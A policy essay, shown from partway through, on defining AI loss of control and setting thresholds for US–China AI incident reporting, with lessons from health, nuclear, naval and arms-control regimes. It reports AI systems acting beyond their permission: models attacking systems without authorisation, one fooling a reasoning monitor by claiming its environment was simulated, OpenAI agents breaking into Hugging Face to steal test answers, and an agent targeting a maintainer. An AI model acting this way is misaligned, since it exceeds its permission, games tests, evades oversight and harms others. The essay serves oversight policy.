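A stop test checks only the last two. Anthropic's problem was closest to the second, since nobody had the information that would have prompted a stop command. The time limit therefore has to include the time people take to notice. If the limit ran from the stop command, none of the incidents would count as loss of control, because nobody sent one. All four would count if control required people to notice an unauthorised action within an hour of its start, including the January incident, which went undiscovered until August.

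Stopping the system may not stop the harm. The software that Mythos 5 published stayed online for about an hour, until the repository's security systems removed it. A complete rule would need a second time limit, for undoing the effects of the system's actions.

The definition also needs a test of whether oversight works, such as the share of known violations that a monitor catches. When Anthropic ran its monitors on records of the incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that checks a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The test should therefore include cases in which the system's own account is wrong. Even a good score would not guarantee that oversight works outside the test. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of behaviour relevant to loss of control,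 and none gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory.

"Unauthorised" also needs a definition. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Whether a model reached the internet is a poor criterion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions. A list of permitted systems, written before each test, would be easier to apply.

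Finally, someone must have the authority to decide whether an incident counts as loss of control. Anthropic first assessed its own incidents, then revised its assessment within weeks. It has since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to records and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. A foreign government might not accept an American organisation's judgement of an American company, but it would have less to dispute if the definition relied on recorded times and a list of permitted systems instead of on what a model was trying to do. The company's home government could certify the records, and the country whose network the agent entered could decide whether the time limits had passed.

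## Deciding which AI incidents must be reported to other countries

The United States and China agreed on a channel in September, but neither has published a threshold for deciding which AI incidents to report to the other. Gomez and colleagues have written a procedure that could serve as a starting point. They began with 27 considerations from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, and kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent and seemed practical to assess. They left out whether anyone acted on purpose, because assessors can rarely tell early on.

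### Eight criteria

An assessor works through the criteria in this order:

1. AI causation: was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: does an existing rule exclude this kind of incident, such as military use?
3. Immediate triggers: did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
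4. Patterns: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Harm: is it of a recognised kind, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share?

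There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An immediate trigger leads straight to "escalate", even if nobody has been hurt.

The scope criterion matters most between rival countries. Gomez and colleagues propose no new exclusions but accept those in existing laws, many of which leave out military AI. The incident in which American forces reportedly almost boarded a Chinese freighter would therefore be excluded at the second step, although it is the kind of incident where a call between the two governments is most needed.

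### The test on ten incidents

The researchers applied the criteria to ten cases and classified five as "escalate": the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the sexualised images made with Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. In one operation, Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news. In the other, a network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda where AI companies would collect it as training data. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

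Two cases received an alert. One concerned an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million authentication tokens. Little harm followed, but criminals could have done the same. The other alert concerned an AI coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The criteria excluded the alleged ricin plot, the school shooting and the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets.

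Some of these results depend on reading the criteria broadly. Hacking isn't among the immediate triggers, so the researchers presumably counted the espionage campaign as a loss of developer control. They rated the Grok images and the psychological harm "escalate" because they assessed each as a pattern and judged the total harm severe, although neither reached level 4 in any single category. Two assessors who followed the scale strictly might have issued only alerts.

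The test also used only ten cases. The researchers chose them to cover particular kinds of risk and judged them by their own criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Nobody had independently established which cases deserved an international response, so the test can't show how often the procedure is right.

### Data, definitions and triggers

Gomez and colleagues' main conclusion is that a trigger depends on definitions, which in turn depend on data that someone holds. Suppose a rule required notice when psychological harm from chatbots rose by a fifth. OpenAI has counted users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, while Anthropic has counted conversations with "disempowerment potential", which it found in fewer than one in 1,000. A government could not add these figures together, so it could not tell whether the trigger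 had been met.

Data collection also depends on definitions, because a company has to decide what counts as a risk factor before it can collect data on it. Governments that want comparable figures would have to supply definitions early, even if they are rough.

Information about an incident is also often split between organisations. Developers see most of the early warning signs but have little reason to report them, and they often can't see the harm that follows. Hospitals and police may see the harm without knowing that AI was involved. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

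### What companies have to report now

The main legal duties fall on companies, which report to their regulators:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to the national authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Developer to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
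| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

The reporting periods in the EU rules are upper limits. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it. National authorities must then notify the Commission immediately. The reporting duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

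The OECD's categories of incident and hazard are meant to give regulators common terms. *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count: harms to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities and the environment. It also adds the categories of serious incident, serious hazard and disaster. The OECD's categories create no duty to report, so although a near miss can count as a hazard, a company doesn't have to report it for that reason.

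None of these rules provides for sending reports to a rival government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. Officials must weigh national security before sharing a report.

### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues find four design patterns that cause current rules to miss incidents. The laws themselves support most of this account, but the details differ.

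#### Waiting for harm

A developer that notices the theft of its model's weights may never learn what the thieves do with them. If it must report the theft only once someone is hurt, the report will come too late to help. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 covers such a theft only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. That definition comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers. The definition that governs companies' reports leaves out property damage, so it would not require a company to report a theft that cost it billions but injured nobody.

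California's legislators deliberately narrowed SB 53. One change to the bill limited some types of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the narrowed law. That month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

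SB 53 has one reporting trigger that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Escaping from a test environment through a software flaw may not meet this trigger, because it doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. A lawyer could still argue that the escape qualifies, since the test was about hacking and not deception.

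The EU's position is less clear than Gomez and colleagues suggest when they write that the AI Act requires actual harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and doesn't mention injury. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident takes precedence over the Code's wording. A company could argue that a theft isn't a serious incident until harm follows, and a regulator could reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property. The Code mentions near misses only as background in a report on a serious incident.

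#### Judging incidents one at a time

SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident, so thousands of small harms with the same cause may never reach its threshold. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, but only if they are already serious. The EU comes closest to a rule on patterns with its two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", which includes unlawful acts likely to harm people's collective interests, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*.

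#### Thresholds that nobody can test

The AI Act counts an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, but an engineer who finds a fault can't easily tell whether it infringes one of them. Disruption to infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible" to meet the Act's threshold. If an AI agent caused a two-week blackout in Italy, the power company could argue that the disruption was reversible because power was restored. Any deaths would still make the blackout a serious incident, but the reporting deadline would be ten days instead of two.

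California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are easier to test, but Gomez and colleagues point out that these exclude moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users. Gomez and colleagues slightly overstate the gap, because SB 53 makes even a single injury reportable if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control.

#### Looking for an event where there is none

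Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". These harms go unreported if a reporting rule doesn't count them as incidents, but if it does, the rule's trigger is always met and officials will start to ignore it.

The researchers suggest borrowing an approach from banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and act when losses exceed it. Suppose 0.07% of a chatbot's 700 million weekly users, or 490,000 people, usually show warning signs. If the company must report when the share reaches 0.08%, it would report at 560,000 people. This threshold is measurable, but it treats the first 490,000 as normal. The level when monitoring starts may already be too high, so someone would have to decide separately whether it is acceptable.

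### Triggers in health, nuclear safety and finance

Other fields have dealt with several of these problems. The International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has accepted, require governments to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza is always notifiable, however few people are ill. For other events, officials answer four questions:

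- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government that answers "yes" to at least two of the questions must notify the organisation within 24 hours of its assessment. The questions are needed because a list can't include diseases that are still unknown. When SARS appeared in 2002, the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and China first reported the outbreak about three months after it began. Countries adopted the present system in 2005, which also lets the organisation ask a government about reports from other sources, such as the press.

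Officials who apply these questions to the same event don't always reach the same answer. In 2009, Haustein and colleagues asked the national offices that handle these notifications to assess ten invented events. For six of the events, typically about 80% of the offices agreed that notification was required. For the other four, the offices were split almost evenly. American and Chinese officials judging AI incidents would probably agree less often, because the officials in the study shared a profession and a common set of instructions.

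Reporting an incident can also harm the country that reports it. After South Africa reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from the region within days. A government that reported an AI incident to a rival might similarly fear sanctions, or an attack exploiting the weakness it had revealed.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers accidents at both private and state plants. A government must notify countries that may be affected if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in an amount that could matter for their safety. It therefore can't wait until someone is harmed, or excuse its own silence by blaming a company. But neighbouring countries can also detect radiation themselves. Workers at a Swedish power plant noticed fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident,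 and the wind direction showed where it had come from. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not tell from its own network whose models had broken in.

The nuclear event scale handles near misses better. It rates events from 1 to 7, and an event can reach level 3 because safety systems failed, even if no radiation escaped, as happened with the 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain. An AI scale could similarly give a high rating to an agent that got past every safeguard but did no damage. But nuclear engineers know which layers of protection a plant should have, while AI companies have no common list. Nuclear ratings are also too slow to serve as an alarm. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and took a month to raise it to level 7.

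The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, sets thresholds for computer failures at banks and other financial firms. These include affecting more than 10% of clients or 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, affecting at least two EU countries, and costing more than €100,000. A failure that affects critical services generally counts as major if it passes two of the thresholds. Failures that are too small on their own count together if they have the same apparent cause and happen at least twice in six months. SB 53 has no such rule for counting failures together.

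This works because a bank can count its own clients and hours of downtime, and its regulator can inspect the records. An AI developer can't count the people hurt by somebody else's use of its model. Governments also know much less about what happens inside AI companies than inside banks or nuclear plants. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the companies write the assessments, and a quarterly summary can't replace a prompt report.

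All of these models are harder to copy between rivals. Regulators who share information under DORA are on the same side, and the health regulations use an international organisation as an intermediary. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the current channel between the two countries as an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body supporting it.

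### Two events and a draft trigger

A hypothetical reporting trigger for two rival governments can show what such a rule would have to specify. Its structure comes from the health regulations. The 72-hour deadline and part of the list come from *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

> A government must notify the other government within 72 hours of learning that someone has stolen an advanced model's weights from an operator in its country, or that such an operator's AI system has broken into a network without the operator's permission. It must also notify the other government of any AI incident involving an operator in its country if at least two of these are true: someone has died or an essential service has stopped for a day; the system did something its operator did not intend; the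 same failure could affect the other country; and the other government could mistake the incident for a deliberate attack.

The break-in at Hugging Face is on the list because OpenAI had not permitted its models to enter the company's network. The American and Chinese governments would probably agree on that immediately. Without the list, they might disagree about how many of the four conditions were met. An American official could say that only one was, because the models did something unintended but were looking for answers that only Hugging Face had. A Chinese official could say that three were, because the same models might have entered a Chinese network next, and the Chinese government would have taken them for American government hackers.

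The deadline is harder to set. If the US government learned that the models were OpenAI's only when the company announced it on 21 July, it had until 24 July to call the Chinese government, which could already have read the news. If OpenAI had said nothing, the US government wouldn't have known, and could have stayed silent without breaking the agreement. For the trigger to work, each country would therefore need a law requiring companies to report the same events to their own government by an earlier deadline. The notice would also have to include useful details, such as the internet addresses the agents used, so that Chinese companies could check their own records.

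The second event is the Claude Code espionage campaign by hackers linked to the Chinese state, which Anthropic detected and disrupted. Here the result depends on the word "operator":

| | The operator is Anthropic | The operator is the hacking group |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system break in without the operator's permission? | Yes | No |
| Which government would have the duty to notify? | The United States | China, if the group is based there |
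| Is notice due? | Yes | No, since at most one of the four conditions is true |

If Anthropic is the operator, the United States would have to tell China that hackers linked to the Chinese government have been misusing an American product. The notice would mainly help the hackers by revealing what Anthropic could detect. The drafters could avoid this by defining the operator as whoever gave the system its instructions. Neither government would then have to report deliberate hacking, and neither would have reported it under the other definition.

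That definition also gives governments a way to avoid reporting accidents. In the first days after a break-in, investigators may not know whether anyone instructed the AI system, so a government that wanted to hide an accident could say that it suspected a human hacker and was still investigating. The drafters could mostly prevent this by requiring notice after 72 hours unless the government had evidence that someone ordered the break-in. The government would still judge its own evidence, but it could no longer withhold notice just because it was uncertain.

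## Agreements that work without definitions, and definitions that fail

Governments may need agreed definitions less than the problems with the draft trigger for AI incidents suggest. The word "operator" caused difficulty in that draft, and each rewording created another gap. But rivals have signed and kept agreements without ever defining the main terms, and have spent decades on definitions that had very little effect.

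### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons but doesn't define them. Neither does the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons outright, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons*. States share a settled understanding that a nuclear weapon gets its explosive effect mainly from nuclear chain reactions and is delivered by a missile, bomb or similar munition, and the physics leaves few borderline cases.

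The NPT defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Anyone could check whether a country met this test, and the definition has kept the group to five countries. The treaty also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a government can't avoid its obligations by saying that a device is for civil engineering, such as digging canals.

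By contrast, the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has characteristics suited to war. This definition, together with a later article on peaceful explosions, let Argentina and Brazil argue that they could set off nuclear devices for civilian purposes, a loophole that the NPT had closed without defining a nuclear weapon.

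The NPT also relies on inspectors, who track nuclear material and so don't have to decide whether an object is a weapon. Their threshold for plutonium is 8 kilograms, which they treat as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb.

Other undefined terms in the NPT have caused lasting disputes. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries whose pilots train to drop them, and Russia has a similar arrangement with Belarus. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds that the treaty's ordinary meaning, its negotiating record and later practice all leave it deeply ambiguous whether such sharing is allowed. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* points out that the treaty also never defines the "peaceful purposes" for which countries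 may use nuclear technology. Governments want different things on these questions, and some would probably not have signed a treaty with clearer wording.

### Warships at close quarters

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made mock attacks. The two countries responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It defines "ship", "aircraft" and "formation" so that crews know whom the rules cover, but it does not define "incident".

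The U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement relies mostly on a list of banned acts. According to the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its own forces, crews may not aim guns at the other side's ships to simulate an attack, fire flares towards them or shine searchlights onto their bridges. A captain doesn't have to decide whether a Soviet ship is being provocative, only whether it has done something on the list. The two navies also share a code of signals for announcing what a ship is about to do.

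After an incident, the navies talk through a naval attaché, and under the American instruction these exchanges are not diplomatic protests. The crew must submit a detailed report within 15 working days, with a chronology, a chart of the movements and, if possible, video. The two sides discuss the cases at an annual review, but nobody rules on who was at fault.

Naval staffs negotiated all this in two nine-day sessions, largely out of political view, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. They managed it partly by leaving out fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, which the Soviet side wanted and the US Navy refused. A historian at the Naval War College argues in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the promise that the two sides could return to the issue.

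The two navies still had no agreed distance 45 years later. In February 2017 a Russian attack jet flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots, and each navy could argue its own view of whether the pass was safe. The same article suggests that fixed distances may now make sense, since radar and GPS make them easy to measure.

The agreement seems to have worked anyway. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said the frequency of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s ...", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lehman was an interested party, and the end of the Vietnam War had removed one reason for the two navies to encounter each other. But relations between the superpowers were poor in the early 1980s, so better relations can't explain the improvement. In July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea, the two navies were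 still holding their annual review, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

The United States and China could not simply copy the agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that most Chinese harassment of American ships comes from law enforcement vessels, trawlers and small cargo ships, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind. An AI agreement that covered only armed forces would have the same weakness, because private companies run most of the advanced systems.

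### One sentence about nuclear launch

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the American account, which Lonergan quotes, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The account doesn't define human control.

The sentence is clear about software that launches a missile by itself, but less clear about a president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning of an attack. The president would still make the decision, so an American official could say that a human was in control. A Chinese official could reply that a person who can't check the warning has very little control. The experts' competing definitions of meaningful human control would not settle the disagreement, since neither government has adopted them.

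The sentence could do without a definition because its subject was narrow and both governments already intended to comply. Neither wanted to hand the launch decision to a machine, so they gave up nothing by making the promise, and it needed no inspectors. The promise is useful as reassurance, but it is weak evidence that undefined terms are good enough, because nobody has yet had to apply it to a disputed case.

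The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit uses almost the same phrase about a much larger subject, affirming that "AI must be kept under human control". Most people can picture a machine launching a nuclear missile, but no violation is equally obvious for AI in general, which includes trading programs and coding agents that nobody watches step by step.

### Terrorism and aggression

The UN's talks on a comprehensive terrorism convention began in 2000, based on an Indian draft, and were still deadlocked more than two decades later. Early on, delegates came close to agreeing on the basic definition, which was roughly that a terrorist act unlawfully and intentionally causes death, serious injury or major damage in order to intimidate a population or compel a government to act.

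Negotiations on the UN's draft comprehensive convention on terrorism got stuck on who should be exempt. One version leaves the actions of "armed forces" during an armed conflict to humanitarian law. A rival version from the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation exempts "the parties" to a conflict, and specifically covers situations of foreign occupation. If a militant group blew up an occupying army's barracks, the second version would more clearly exempt the attack from the convention.

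If delegates applied Chalmers's method of elimination and stopped using the word "terrorism", they would still disagree about whether other countries should have to prosecute or extradite the bombers. A better definition can't resolve that disagreement, because each side knows exactly what effect the other's wording would have.

Governments made more progress on particular acts, and have separate treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking, bombings and the financing of terrorism. The 1999 financing treaty also contains a general definition much like the one in the stalled draft, and nearly every country has joined it. But the old disagreement continued, as several governments added reservations that exempted struggles against foreign occupation and others objected to them.

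In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined aggression as one state's use of armed force against another's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. It also listed observable acts that qualify, such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. However, the Security Council, where five countries have a veto, could decide that a listed act wasn't aggression or that an unlisted one was.

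When governments founded the International Criminal Court in 1998, they gave it jurisdiction over the crime of aggression but postponed defining it. The definition they agreed on in 2010 reused the list of acts from the General Assembly's 1974 definition, applied only to leaders, and required a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter. Much of the argument had been about whether the court could act without the Security Council's approval. The court could not hear aggression cases until 2018, and it still can't prosecute aggression by nationals of non-member countries, including American, Chinese and Russian leaders.

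A court can also manage without a definition. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war in 1946, although its charter never defined the term. The facts were extreme, and the victors had set up the court.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. From 2024 an expert group had the task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this a "carefully crafted formula". The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text without agreeing on whether it would ever be binding.

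The group's draft, known as the rolling text, is divided into boxes. In the May 2025 version, the first box describes the weapons as systems that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. Later boxes would prohibit weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the rest, for example through limits on the targets, area and length of an operation.

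The choice between "and" and "or" affects real weapons. Suppose an operator chooses a particular ship before launching a missile, which then recognises the ship by itself and hits it. The missile identifies the target but a human selected it, so the missile meets a definition that requires either task but not one that requires both. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revisions of the first box on 3 and 4 September 2025, followed on 5 September by the chair's further thoughts on which functions are critical.

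Many governments were still willing to go ahead. That November, a group of states declared in a paper published by the United Nations (2025) that the unfinished text was "a sufficient basis" for fulfilling the group's mandate. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a Peruvian ambassador had proposed in October 2026 negotiating a protocol, to be drafted by 2028. A week after the proposal, 163 countries voted for a related UN resolution.

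The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and had to decide by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, favours a treaty and gives a detailed account of how the proposal shrank:

| Stage | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
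| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

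None of the wording weakened that week concerned what an autonomous weapon is. Russia objected to "negotiate" because it understood what the word meant. "Elaborate" isn't necessarily weaker. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The important change in Geneva was from "protocol" to "instrument". A perfect definition of autonomous weapons probably wouldn't have changed the conference's outcome, although the experts will need one if governments ever agree to a ban.

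### How wording fails

The word "instrument" is an example of deliberate vagueness, which lets governments sign a text while they still disagree. In the 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations between the United States and China, the English text "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses 承认, which can also mean "recognises". Both governments opened embassies and still argue about the sentence. Such vagueness is fairly safe when both sides know about it and nobody has to act on the disputed part. It is riskier in an incident channel, where an officer has to decide within hours whether to call.

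Governments can also define a term to exclude their own weapons, which fits Dong's argument that they compete over definitions. In 2011 Britain's defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent. No weapon could do this, so Britain could have supported a ban on autonomous weapons without giving any up. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also excludes submerged submarines, according to the U.S. Navy.

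Precise terms make evasion easier. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that met thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips, which was set at 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 complied with the rule, and a year later American officials replaced the test.

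Even a good technical definition can become outdated. The 1972 agreement defines aircraft as *manned* military craft, which covered nearly everything that worried the two navies at the time. That definition excludes the American MQ-9 drone that a Russian fighter collided with over the Black Sea in March 2023, after Russian jets had dumped fuel on it.

The term "AI" has the opposite problem. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that it covers too many technologies to be a useful subject for regulation. The paper's survey of military AI includes software that nominates targets, drone swarms, chatbots for paperwork and programs that predict when an engine will need repair. An objection to one often doesn't apply to another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues suggest that policymakers name the type of system, what it can do, the stage of work it is used for and how people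 control it. For the chatbot that reportedly sent American forces towards a Chinese freighter, the description might be "large language models that summarise intelligence for officers, with an analyst checking each report".

This is good advice for safety rules, because a rule for target selection makes little sense for engine repairs. It is less suitable for an incident channel. If the channel covered only language models, it would exclude a false report from an image recognition program, although the danger to the freighter would be the same. Wood and colleagues accept that laws may need "AI" as an umbrella term to set their scope. The channel could also use the broad term to set its scope, and define precisely which events require a call.

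### Lists, annexes, scenarios and referees

A list of acts is the quickest substitute for a general definition, as the two navies found, but it misses whatever its drafters didn't foresee. The United States and the Soviet Union needed a second agreement in 1989, 17 years after the first, to cover dangers such as lasers and interference with command networks. A list for AI would need additions much sooner.

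Governments can plan for this by putting the list in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines such a list with a general definition, under which any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The annex lists the chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the agent was not on the list, but the general definition already made it illegal to use as a weapon. Members agreed to add Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. An AI agreement would also need a general definition, because several generations of models can appear in that time.

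Governments can work out what belongs on a list by going through scenarios together. According to the U.S. Navy, the American and Soviet officers who prepared the 1989 agreement met six times between October 1988 and May 1989. They identified specific situations in which their forces might harm each other and drafted rules for them. Chinese and European experts have already discussed a case in which software misidentifies civilian ships, and officials could use it in the same way. Scenarios let two governments agree on what to do in a case without agreeing on why. But they give little guidance on cases that nobody imagined, and officers may be reluctant to describe the failures they fear most.

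That leaves open who decides when a new case fits neither the list nor the scenarios. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to choose a court. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea.

A joint commission without the power to rule is more realistic. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their missile treaties in private. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had not defined testing a system "in an ABM mode", meaning as a defence against ballistic missiles, and in 1978 the commission agreed on what counted. It did less well with a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Washington called a violation from 1983 and Moscow defended until 1989. The commission could clarify a term when both governments wanted it to, but could not make either admit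 a breach. A similar body for AI could consider the freighter case and decide whether a false report that sends forces towards the other country's ship should require a call in future, even if the Pentagon never confirmed that the original false report happened.
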